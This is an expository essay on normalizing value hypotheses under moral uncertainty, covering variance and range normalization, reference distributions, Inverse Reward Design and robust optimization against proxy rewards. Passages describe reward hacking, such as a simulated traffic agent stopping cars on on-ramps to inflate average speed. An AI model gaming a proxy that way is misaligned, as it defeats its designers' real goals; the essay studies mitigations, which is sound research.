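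When options vary continuously, there may be no natural uniform distribution over them. Suppose an agent can donate any amount from $1 to $1,000. On one hypothesis, value rises in proportion to the amount, and on another, in proportion to its logarithm. A uniform distribution could give equal probability to each dollar interval or to each tenfold interval. After variance normalization, the logarithmic hypothesis has 2.6 times as much weight relative to the linear one under the first distribution as under the second.

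A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed drawing "the preferred policy of a random theory" instead of using uniform weights. Duplicate options then make no difference. If there are only two hypotheses and the agent draws them according to its credences, then after normalization the loss from following the other hypothesis's best policy is the same under both. In a choice between those two policies, the agent always picks the more probable hypothesis's policy, though a compromise may be better than either. The agent would also have to recalculate the weights whenever its credences changed.

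### Worlds that differ only in detail

The earlier example of the ink colour belongs to a more general case in Armstrong's post. There are several possible worlds, and the agent learns which one it is in before acting. A policy is then a list with one choice for each world. If world j has probability ρ_j, the policy's expected utility is the sum of the values of those choices, each multiplied by ρ_j. When all policies have equal weight, the choices in different worlds are statistically independent, so their variances add up:

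σ² = Σ ρ_j² σ_j²,

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the choices in world j.

For a hypothesis on which only one world matters, this gives σ = ρ_j σ_j. If we divide that world into 100 equally likely variants that differ only in something irrelevant, each variant contributes (ρ_j/100)² σ_j² to the variance, and the contributions add up to ρ_j² σ_j²/100. The standard deviation is therefore a tenth of what it was, so the hypothesis has ten times the weight. With the two colours of ink, the factor was √2, which is why the weight rose by 41%.

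This happens because a random policy chooses separately for each variant, and over 100 variants the good and bad choices nearly cancel, so almost all policies end up close to average. The best policy makes the right choice all 100 times, so it is as good as before and the range doesn't change.

Dividing a world into variants can easily reverse a decision. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, each with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0. Both worlds matter on hypothesis X, but only the second matters on hypothesis Y, and the hypotheses disagree about which action is right in that world. If neither world is divided, Y determines the choice in the second world only when it has at least about 41% of the credence. If the second world is divided into 100 variants, the threshold falls to only 9%.

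The average variance within decisions behaves differently. Each world is now a separate decision, so the average is

Σ ρ_j σ_j²,

with the probabilities no longer squared. Dividing a world into 100 variants replaces ρ_j σ_j² with 100 × (ρ_j/100) × σ_j², which is the same number. Y needs 41% of the credence however finely anyone describes the second world.

Armstrong's objection therefore applies to variance over uniformly weighted policies, not to broad normalization as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define it. This removes much of his case for normalizing by range. His point about duplicates still holds, because two versions of an option on the same menu count twice unless the measure over options prevents it.

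Even when the options are policies, the effect depends on giving every policy equal probability. Armstrong mentions that the distribution could instead reflect how complex each policy is. Policies that ignore the ink are simpler than those that respond to it. If the policies that ignore it had half the total probability, dividing a world into 100 variants would raise the weight of a hypothesis about that world by about 41% instead of tenfold.

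### The fundamental prior

Broad normalization still needs probabilities for the decisions, and sizes for the options in them. An agent normally has some expectations about what it will face, so it could use its current credences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using its *fundamental prior* instead, meaning its credences before it had any evidence. On a subjective view of probability, this prior would be a brute psychological fact about the agent, while on an objective view, some facts constrain it or fix it completely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no side between these views and assume only that the agent has such a prior.

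Their main reason is that the fundamental prior never changes. Current credences change as the agent learns, so normalizing with them would also change the exchange rates between hypotheses. This is hard to accept if normalization is a claim about how theories really compare, because learning which decisions lie ahead is no evidence about how much they matter. They also point out that an agent using current credences could choose one option knowing that it would then wish it had chosen another.

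A student is deciding whether to become a doctor. On hypothesis H1, only decisions about patients matter, and the standard deviation of utility in those decisions is 10. On H2, it is 5 in every decision. She expects a quarter of her future decisions to concern patients, so H1's overall standard deviation is √(0.25 × 100) = 5, the same as H2's. She has 55% credence in H1, on which medicine is the better career by 10, and 45% in H2, on which it is worse by 10. Dividing these differences by 5 and weighting them by her credences gives 1.1 in favor of medicine and 0.9 against, so medicine is the better choice.

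Once she is a doctor, however, 64% of the decisions she expects to face concern patients. H1's standard deviation rises to 8, the case for medicine falls to 0.69, and she wishes she had chosen another career. If she had, the share would have been 4%, H1's standard deviation 2 and the case for medicine 2.75, and she would have wished she were a doctor. She can work this out in advance, but it doesn't help her choose. With a fixed reference distribution, she would have stood by her decision.

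Changing weights can also leave her worse off on every hypothesis. In Gustafsson's case, suppose her credences stay at one half each, but she learns something about her future decisions that makes one theory's standard deviation more than three times the other's. She then takes the bold option whenever it is better on the theory with the smaller standard deviation. If each theory is equally likely to be the one with the smaller standard deviation, and the bold option is always worth 5 on that theory, her plan has an expected value of 3 on both theories, compared with 4 for playing safe.

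Learning which theory is more probable does no such harm if the standard deviations are fixed. In the original version of the case, where they are also equal, the bold option scores 3.4 and the safe option scores 4 after either piece of news, so she chooses the safe one.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related problem from Tarsney, which arises when an option's value depends on unknown facts. On theory T1, options A, B and C are worth 20, 10 and 0. On T2 they are worth the same in one state, but 0, 10 and 20 in another. The agent has credence 4/9 in T1, 2/9 in T2 with the first state and 3/9 in T2 with the second.

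On T2 the expected values are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Normalization scales up this small difference to match the one on T1, and C wins because T2 has 5/9 of the credence. If the agent then drops its credence in the combination of T2 and the first state to zero and scales up the rest proportionally, T1 has 4/7 of the credence and A wins. A has gained because the agent lost confidence in a view on which A was best.

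If the facts were independent of the theories, just learning that the second state holds would not do this, because T1 would lose credence too. Still, the example shows that uncertainty about the facts can inflate a theory's influence. They tentatively suggest treating uncertainty about facts and theories together. Here that means putting T2's values on a common scale before averaging over the states, which makes A win both times.

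### What a fixed prior costs

Since people have different priors, the correct exchange rate already varies from person to person, so perhaps it may also vary from one decision to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this as a possible motivation for using current credences, and say that their arguments for variance would still work with suitable changes. They are disinclined to use current credences because of the prospect of regret.

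The case for using current credences is strongest when normalization is meant to divide influence among hypotheses, because influence matters only in decisions that actually come up. A fundamental prior could give hypotheses equal influence over decisions the agent has long known it will never face.

For example, suppose someone's prior assigns a one-in-a-million chance to facing decisions that affect 10^20 people, and otherwise they expect decisions that affect ten billion. Because total utilitarianism's stakes grow with the population, the improbable decisions account for nearly all of its variance and make its standard deviation about ten million times larger than it would be without them. In ordinary decisions, average utilitarianism would then determine the choice unless the person had more than about 99.99999% credence in total utilitarianism.

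The paper itself objects to exchange rates with this effect. It considers an exchange rate on which the two theories agree about the stakes in worlds of 10^100 people, and calls it partisan towards average utilitarianism. A fundamental prior need not be so extreme, but the proposal doesn't rule out one that is.

Nobody can calculate such a prior for a human being, either. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill describes a simple case with theories that only rank options. A is better than B on a theory with 99% of the credence, and B is better than A on a theory with 1%. Under a broad rule, B could still win if A and B are close together in the first theory's ranking of all possible options and far apart in the second's. To find out whether B wins, the agent would have to know where both options rank among everything that anyone could do.

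Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that how people should try to make such choices is a separate question. That distinction is reasonable in philosophy, but an agent that has to act still needs values for the variances. If it has an explicit prior over decisions, it could at least estimate them by sampling from that prior, though the sample might miss rare extremes.

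Differences between people's priors are a harder problem. Suppose two people both have 5% credence in a hypothesis on which only one event matters, and 95% credence in a rival on which only a different event matters. Both give the rival's event a prior probability of one half, so its normalized gap is 2, which comes to 1.9 when weighted by credence. If one person gives the first event a prior probability of one in a hundred, its normalized gap is about 10, or 0.5 after weighting, so that person follows the rival. If the other person's prior for it is one in ten thousand, the gap is about 100, or 5 after weighting, so that person follows the first hypothesis.

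These two people could agree about every fact and every credence and still disagree permanently about what to do. Shared evidence usually brings people's forecasts together, even when they start far apart, but it cannot do so here because the fundamental prior is the part of their beliefs that evidence never changes.

For comparisons between people, the paper's answer relies on the philosopher John Broome's result that if people disagree about probabilities, no coherent set of social preferences can always respect their unanimous preferences. Anyone combining preferences therefore has to choose one probability distribution anyway. This answer doesn't help two people who are each trying to resolve their own moral uncertainty. They could agree to use observed frequencies instead of their priors, but then states that nobody has yet seen would get no weight.

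## Training data as the reference distribution

Recorded data are an attractive reference distribution because they are already available, anyone who has them can compute the same standard deviations, and they reflect the circumstances in which the agent usually acts. If the value hypotheses are reward functions learned from data, it is natural to measure their spread on the same data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that researchers commonly normalize reward models to remove differences in scale.

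*Correlated Proxies* suggests a further reason to use the training data. When people write a reward function, they usually imagine the system's typical behaviour and choose a reward that captures their goals under it. If so, the numbers in a reward function are most trustworthy in typical circumstances, and it makes sense to measure them there. However, the hypotheses may disagree mainly about things that rarely appear in the data.

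### Hypotheses that barely vary on the data

In the running example, the agent has 90% credence in H1, which values only good service, and 10% in H2, which values only the rare third outcome. If poor and good service each make up about half of the data, good service scores 1.8, and the third outcome's score depends on how rare it is.

| Share of the third outcome in the data | σ for H2 | Score of third outcome |
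|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.3% | 0.055 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 100 |

H2 wins once the third outcome makes up less than about 0.3% of the data. The rarer an outcome is, the less information the data usually contain about it, yet the more good service the agent will give up to bring it about. The same thing happens with sampled answers. *CONCUR* (2026) calculates that if one of eight answers scores lower than the rest, it ends up 2.47 standard deviations below the mean, however small the gap.

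The effect is weaker for a hypothesis that also values something common. Suppose H2 assigns 1 to the third outcome and 0.2 to good service. With the third outcome at 0.1% of the data, H2's standard deviation is about 0.10 instead of 0.032, because the data vary a great deal in whether service is good. The third outcome scores 0.96 and good service scores 1.99, so the agent provides good service.

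If the third outcome never occurs in the data, this version of H2 has a standard deviation of 0.1 whatever value it assigns to that outcome. The third outcome wins if H2 assigns it more than ten times the value of good service. That seems reasonable for a hypothesis with 10% credence, since the ratio is a real comparison within H2. But the data don't limit the ratio, so a version of H2 that assigns the third outcome a million times the value of good service would have the same standard deviation.

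### Outcomes missing from the data

The original H2, which values only the third outcome, has a standard deviation of zero on data that do not contain that outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a constant function unscaled because it cannot affect any choice. That reason does not apply to H2, which is constant only on the data and can still affect a choice that involves the third outcome.

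Leaving H2 unscaled gives the third outcome a score of 0.1, so good service wins easily. But H2's unit is then arbitrary again, so writing H2 with large enough numbers would make the third outcome win.

Programmers often avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the variance. If the constant is 10⁻⁶, H2's standard deviation becomes 0.001. Dividing by this multiplies H2's function by 1,000 and gives the third outcome a score of 100. If the constant is 1, the score is 0.1 again, and H1's score also falls, to about 0.8. The constant therefore determines what the agent does, even though the programmer may have chosen it only to prevent an error message.

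One could instead add one to the count of every outcome, a standard way to avoid estimating a probability as zero. If the third outcome appears in none of the n records, its estimated probability is then 1/(n + 3). H2 loses at first but wins after about 320 records. Each further record without the third outcome strengthens the agent's preference for bringing it about.

Whether a rare outcome appears in the training data also depends on chance. An outcome with a true frequency of one in a thousand is missing from about 37% of data sets with 1,000 records. If two agents have the same credences and the same environment, one could therefore score the outcome at 3.2 while the other, whose data lack it, gives it whatever score its convention for zero variance implies.

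### Inverse Reward Design

The problem of missing outcomes takes a different form in robot design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her function assigns dirt a higher reward than grass and contains no sensible value for lava. If the robot then encounters lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight through.

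Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written function, the *proxy*, as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot assumes that she chose a proxy that works well in the training environment. More exactly, if the true reward is w, the probability that she writes a given proxy is proportional to

exp(β × expected value, according to w, of the behaviour the proxy produces in training),

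where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution over true rewards, so the robot ends up with many value hypotheses and a credence in each. Since the training environment contains no lava, a true reward that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it predict the same proxy equally well. The robot learns how dirt compares with grass, but its beliefs about lava stay where they started.

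Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid of cells called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for the terrain in training, but for lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot that reasoned about the designer's intentions entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, though it did worse when the designer had based the proxy on the output of a terrain classifier.

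The robot in the experiments showed this caution because it sampled reward functions from its posterior and chose the path with the best worst-case reward among them. Maximizing expected reward under the same posterior would not have made it cautious. As the paper's appendix explains, that is the same as maximizing the average of the reward functions. If a robot thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value for lava is zero, and it will cross the lava whenever that is shorter.

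Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that the approach assumes the proxy leads to near-optimal behaviour where the designer intended to use it. They study environments where this assumption is false and the proxy has errors in familiar situations as well as unfamiliar ones.

### Why a worst-case planner needs a zero point

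Adding a constant to one hypothesis's utility function never changes the choice of an agent that averages, but it can change the decision of a worst-case planner. Suppose two routes have these values on two equally probable hypotheses:

| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Route B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Route A, with 5 added on the second | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
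| Route B, with 5 added on the second | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |

The average favours A by 1 both before and after the change. The worst case switches from favouring B to favouring A, even though the second hypothesis still ranks the routes the same way. A worst-case planner compares levels of value across hypotheses, so it needs some outcome or behaviour whose value is set to zero under every hypothesis.

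Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Setting the reward of the initial state to zero tends to make the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Setting the reward of the average features of training behaviour to zero tends to make it look for paths like those it would have taken in training. The third option subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all trajectories, which roughly controls for how much reward is available. Training behaviour worked best as the reference point in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps usually still offered a path much like the training ones. The researchers expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

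All three fix the zero point but not the unit. Suppose that, relative to a common zero, route C is worth −2 on one hypothesis and 5 on another, while route D is worth 5 and −1. D has the better worst case. Multiplying the second hypothesis's values by 3 lowers D's worst case to −3, while C's stays at −2, so C wins. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the prior over reward functions and β together determine the unit. That prior may be sensible, but it does not give the hypotheses equal variance.

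Standardizing a utility function sets both its zero point and its scale, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ. In the running example, with the third outcome at 0.1% of the data, good service then scores about 1 on H1 and −0.03 on H2, while the third outcome scores −1 on H1 and 31.6 on H2. A worst-case planner therefore provides good service, while the averaging agent pursues the third outcome. Subtracting the means doesn't affect the averaging agent's choice, because it shifts every outcome's weighted sum by the same amount, but it does affect the planner's. Without the subtraction, each outcome would have a worst case of 0 and the planner would be indifferent.

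Reward models for language models have a similar problem. A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers learns only the difference between the answers' scores, so its scores for each prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum or median score across several models is meaningless if each has its own constant, and adds a training penalty that pulls the scores towards zero.

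### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* standardizes two reward functions in exactly this way, but to define what makes a proxy reasonable. Its reference distribution D is the occupancy distribution of a *reference policy*, meaning some existing behaviour such as ordinary human driving. A proxy P̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

E_D[ (P̃ − mean of P̃)/σ_P̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] = r, with r above zero.

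The means and standard deviations are also computed under D. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states that the reference policy never visits, and by large amounts in states it rarely visits. *Correlated Proxies* describes this as an advantage, since real proxies go badly wrong in such states.

In its traffic simulation, for instance, the true reward is low total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But an agent that optimizes average speed learns to stop its cars on the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while everyone behind them waits. Human drivers almost never do this, so it hardly affects the correlation. The true reward was −2,280 under the reference policy and −57,380 for the agent trained on the proxy. Adding a penalty on the square root of the chi-square divergence from D raised it to −1,150,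 compared with −930 for an agent trained on the true reward.

### Planning against the worst unit-variance reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) turns the definition into a set of value hypotheses. The set contains every reward function with mean 0 and variance 1 under D and correlation r with the proxy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across this set. This method normalizes variance but uses the worst case instead of a weighted sum, so it does not use credences.

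The set is infinite, but the worst case has a simple formula. Let P be the standardized proxy. Every reward in the set can be written as

R = r·P + √(1 − r²)·Q,

where Q also has mean 0 and variance 1 under D and has no correlation with P. The agent knows how well a policy π does on P. It knows nothing about Q, so it assumes the Q that is worst for π. By the basic chi-square limit, a unit-variance function can lose at most √χ²(π‖D) when the agent moves from D to π. Because Q is uncorrelated with P, the part of the move that lies along P cannot hurt, which leaves

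improvement in true reward ≥ r·E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ²(π‖D) − E_π[P]²).

The improvement is relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. Liu and colleagues reach the same result through a longer derivation. For example, if r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations with a divergence of 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the divergence is 20, the bound is 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, and the policy may be worse than the reference. *Correlated Proxies* gives bounds of about 0.82 and −0.85 for these cases, so the new bound is somewhat tighter.

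Doubling the standard deviation of every reward in the set would double all the improvements and leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so Liu and colleagues can set the standard deviation to 1 without knowing the true reward's unit. An agent with a short list of hypotheses could not do this, because rescaling one hypothesis by itself may change which one is worst.

In the running example, with H1 as the proxy and r = 0.9, the formula strongly favours good service. Making good service certain has a guaranteed improvement of about 0.9. Making the third outcome certain has a worst case of about −14.7, because a unit-variance reward can assign a very large loss to an outcome that makes up 0.1% of the data. Dividing by a small standard deviation still magnifies the rare outcome, but this now leads the agent to avoid it.

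### What happened in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, the penalty method from *Correlated Proxies*. Besides traffic, the environments were lockdown decisions in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for a simulated diabetic, a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. All the agents trained only on the proxy. The pandemic proxy leaves out political costs, for example, and the tomato proxy includes a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.

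| Environment | r | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
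| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst cases are measured in standard deviations and exclude states that the reference policy never visited. The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, sometimes by a factor of thousands. On the true reward, it did better than ORPO in two environments and worse in three.

The reference policy has a worst case of exactly zero because it does not move away from D. Every max-min policy in the table has a worst case below zero, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement in any of the five environments. By the method's own criterion, the agent should have kept the reference policy. The true reward still rose in all five environments, which suggests that the set contains many implausible candidates for the true reward.

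A smaller set of candidate rewards helps. Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the candidates to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The policies trained this way had worst cases of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, which include some that the proxy lacks, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

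This version also has trouble with small variances, because it first rescales the features to be uncorrelated and equally large under D. That means dividing by a small number for any combination of features that hardly varies. Approximations that discard such combinations would save computation, but Liu and colleagues warn that they could badly distort the worst-case reward.

The results also depend heavily on r, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, the max-min policy had a lower true reward than the reference policy at seven of the nine values. In the tomato grid, it scored 8.24 at r = 0.4 but only 0.16 at r = 0.7. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of steps on which someone has measured the true reward.

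### Unseen states under averaging and worst-case planning

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits and the actions it takes in them. The set puts no limit on rewards elsewhere, so a policy with any chance of reaching an unseen state has an infinitely bad worst case. If every available policy has some such chance, the method rates them all equally.

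To compare policies anyway, Liu and colleagues assume a lowest possible reward, R_min, for unseen steps in the tomato grid. The worst case is then −1.37 + 0.0000101 × R_min for the max-min policy and −1.09 + 0.0000309 × R_min for a version of ORPO with a better estimate of the divergence. The max-min policy has the better worst case only if R_min is below about −13,500 standard deviations. No amount of data from the reference policy could show whether R_min is that low, so it has much the same role as the constant added to a zero variance.

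It can also be hard to tell which states are unseen. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments, a neural network estimates how much more often a step occurs under the new policy than under the reference policy. It flagged no unseen steps in the pandemic or insulin environments, but Liu and colleagues think it may have failed to detect them.

An averaging agent has no such infinities as long as its hypotheses assign finite values. It adds up the values they assign to an unseen state, each weighted by credence and divided by σ, and may seek or avoid the state depending on the result. Suppose a robot can cross three cells of unfamiliar terrain or take a detour worth −1. Four equally probable hypotheses, with equal standard deviations on the data, value each cell at −5, −1, 1 and 5. These values average to zero, so an averaging robot crosses. A worst-case robot plans for a loss of 15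 and takes the detour. If the last hypothesis valued each cell at 50 instead of 5, the averaging robot would go out of its way to reach the terrain, while the worst-case robot would still avoid it.

Averaging can let an improbable hypothesis lead the agent towards something nobody has seen, as H2 does when its σ is tiny. Worst-case planning prevents this, but it lets any hypothesis in the set rule out an action, however low its credence. It also misses opportunities, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If the hypotheses are instead sampled from the posterior, an improbable one can rule out an action only when it happens to be drawn, but a hypothesis with 1% credence still has about a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50.

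A method between averaging and using the worst case is to take the average reward and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Liampas (2023) tries both this and the worst case in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, where the penalty is a multiple of the variance in a state's reward. The penalty uses variance across hypotheses for one state, whereas normalization uses variance across states for one hypothesis. The rewards still need a common unit, because a hypothesis with large numbers can create most of the disagreement by itself.

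Liampas uses caution mainly as a temporary measure while the agent asks people which of several reward functions works best in the environments it has encountered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare behaviour that optimizes the proxy with behaviour from a reference policy, then use their preferences to learn a correction to the proxy. When asking people is practical, it seems better than averaging or assuming the worst, because it produces evidence about the states that the original data left out.

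## Reachable states and baseline policies

Recorded data omit whatever the agent has never done, even if it could do it tomorrow. A reference distribution could instead cover exactly the states the agent can bring about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward function reachable if it has a non-zero probability of occurring under at least one policy, and the same definition works for states. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* adopts a similar restriction as an axiom, under which two utility functions count as the same if they agree about every strategy open to the agent.

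The set of reachable states is enough to compute a utility function's range, but computing its variance also requires a probability for each state. For example, an agent that passes through up to ten doors in a row, and can stop at any of them, could end up in eleven places. One candidate utility function assigns 1 to the room behind the last door and 0 to everywhere else. If the eleven places are equally likely, this function has a standard deviation of 0.29. If the agent instead tosses a coin at each door to decide whether to go on, it reaches the last room with a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the standard deviation is 0.03. Normalization then gives the function about nine times as much weight, although both distributions cover the same places.

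The coin-tosser is an example of a *baseline policy*, a pattern of behaviour that supplies the weights or a reference point.

### A policy chosen at random

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a uniformly random policy as a baseline. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for instance, scores policies so that random behaviour gets 0 and optimal behaviour gets 1. Armstrong long favoured the same two reference points for moral uncertainty, which amounts to max-mean normalization over policies. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* points out that the difference in utility between them is what an agent ignorant of its utility function would give up to learn it, since until then it could only act at random.

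In *Best utility normalisation method to date* (2019), Armstrong objected that "random" is ill defined. His example is an agent that gets option A by typing "A", gets option B′ by typing the two characters "B′", and does nothing if it types anything else. A random policy could mean picking one of the three results at random or typing at random, which produces A more often than B′. Armstrong suggests twice as often, but on a keyboard with 50 keys it would be closer to 50 times as often. A hypothesis on which only B′ matters would then have about seven times the weight of one on which only A matters, whereas the two weights would be equal if the agent picked among the three results at random.

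Branching causes a similar problem. Suppose option A leads to a further choice among twenty outcomes, while option B leads to only one. B has probability 1/21 if all final outcomes are equally likely, but 1/2 if the options at each step are equally likely.

Armstrong's more basic complaint is that a random policy does things no hypothesis recommends. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show the effect on variance with an example in which Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether animals have moral status.

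| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat study is not a serious contender, but including it changes which application Abdullah funds. If he gives the hypotheses equal credence and the four applications equal weight, the standard deviations are 28.4 on the first hypothesis and 4.8 on the second, and cash beats disease eradication by 1.23 to 1.21. Without the rat study, the standard deviations are 4.1 and 4.5, and disease eradication wins by 2.84 to 2.34.

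Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest equalizing variance only on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. This removes the rat study but keeps the other three applications. The options on the frontier still need weights, and adding many similar options along one part of it can shift the result.

### Sampling favourite policies

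Armstrong's replacement is the *random dictator* policy. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and follows the policy that is best on that hypothesis, so policies that are not best on any hypothesis get no weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested the same distribution a year earlier in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

The two proposals differ in what they do with the distribution. Christiano recommended it for normalizing by the mean or the variance. Armstrong divides each utility function by

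E[u_i | best policy for i] − E[u_i | random dictator],

which is max-mean with the random dictator in place of the random policy. He notes that this counts credence twice. Suppose two hypotheses have credences of 90% and 10%, and on each, its own best policy is worth 1 and the other's is worth 0. The random dictator is worth 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, so the distances to the best policy are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing the credences by these distances gives weights of 9 and 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1. The same thing happens if ten hypotheses have equal credence and nine of them agree. Armstrong considers using the square roots of the credences instead, but finds that the obvious fixes make the weights jump when credences or utility functions change slightly.

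Variance normalization avoids the double counting in this case. Both functions have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 under the random dictator, so the ratio of the weights is 9 to 1, the same as the ratio of the credences. In the running example, good service scores 3.0 and the third outcome 0.33 if the agent can bring about either for certain. These scores no longer depend on how rare the third outcome is in the data.

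The favourite-policy distribution also limits the influence of an improbable hypothesis. If a hypothesis has credence p, its best policy has probability at least p under this distribution. By the chi-square limit, no policy's utility under that hypothesis can be more than √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this bound by the credence gives √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.001 when the credence is one in a million.

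Losses have no such limit. Suppose that on some improbable hypothesis all the favourite policies are almost equally good, but a compromise between them is much worse. The compromise is not one of the favourites, so it does not affect the standard deviation, which is therefore small. Dividing by it can rule out the compromise. If the favourites are exactly equal, Armstrong's formula divides by zero. He takes this to mean that the agent must choose a policy that is optimal on that hypothesis and use the other hypotheses only to break ties, which again excludes the compromise.

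The method can still choose a compromise. A commenter worried that it would miss an option that everyone ranks second, and Armstrong replied with an example of n equally probable hypotheses, each with a different favourite worth 1, a shared second choice worth 1/2 and everything else worth 0. After normalization the shared choice scores n/2 times as much as any favourite, so it wins whenever there are more than two hypotheses.

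### What control is worth

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of these statistics as the amount of utility an agent certain of one hypothesis would give up to move from one way of making decisions to another. That utility has to come from outside the decisions in question, as one commenter explains, because nobody would give up more overall than they gain.

Take a hypothesis on which three policies are worth 0, 1 and 5, with the policy worth 1 as the default.

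| Normalization | The agent pays to move from | To | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Control by an opponent who minimizes its utility | Its own control | 5 |
| Max-mean | A random choice | Its own control | 3 |
| Mean-min | Control by the opponent | A random choice | 2 |
| Mean absolute difference | The worse of two random draws | The better one | 2.2 |
| Mutual worth | The default | Its own control | 4 |

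Variance does not fit, because it is half the average squared gain in utility from moving from the worse of two random draws to the better, and a squared gain is not an amount of utility. This counts against variance only if one already thinks that influence should depend on the gain itself. The voting-power argument leads to squared differences for a different reason.

The last row comes from *Gains from trade*, Armstrong's 2013 proposal for bargaining between agents of unequal power. In its example, a galactic republic and a slug each divide their utility by what they would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The republic would gain one leaf and the slug would gain a galaxy, so the republic's function gets almost all the weight. This weighting is sensible for a trade between parties with different resources, but it is nearly the opposite of giving them equal say.

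It can also be unstable. A commenter pointed out that if two people value resources linearly and one owns slightly more, the richer one gets everything. Another added that the richer person should then refuse an offer that benefits both but leaves the other slightly ahead. Armstrong accepted the first result as a feature of any method that maximizes a sum of linear functions.

Default policies also appear in economics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several "anchor" policies that researchers use to identify a reward function, including taking no action, keeping the status quo, acting uniformly at random and giving standard medical care. These anchors fix the zero of a function but not its unit. An agent that adds up its candidate utility functions needs the unit too, so it can use a default only together with a second point, such as the best policy.

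### The value of a dollar

Christiano also proposed, in a comment, giving one dollar the same value on every hypothesis. He preferred this to normalizing by the range, which lets remote counterfactuals, such as the value of a policy the agent will never follow, determine what the agent does today.

Armstrong answered that the range covers the *expected* utilities of policies, not the most extreme outcomes. If the best policy gives a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth a million, that chance adds only 1 to the policy's value. Armstrong also objected that a dollar's value is only a local property. Christiano replied that most decisions concern local changes, and that diminishing returns tie local properties to global ones, especially if the agent can gamble.

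Armstrong's first answer helps most when the agent is weak. An agent that could bring about the extreme outcome with certainty would have the whole million in its range.

Christiano then found a sign error in his own argument. A hypothesis gains weight as the agent does more for it, whereas he had assumed it would lose weight and so keep the allocation balanced. With diminishing returns, the next dollar spent on a hypothesis is worth less if that hypothesis already receives a lot of money, so setting that dollar's value to 1 scales the hypothesis up.

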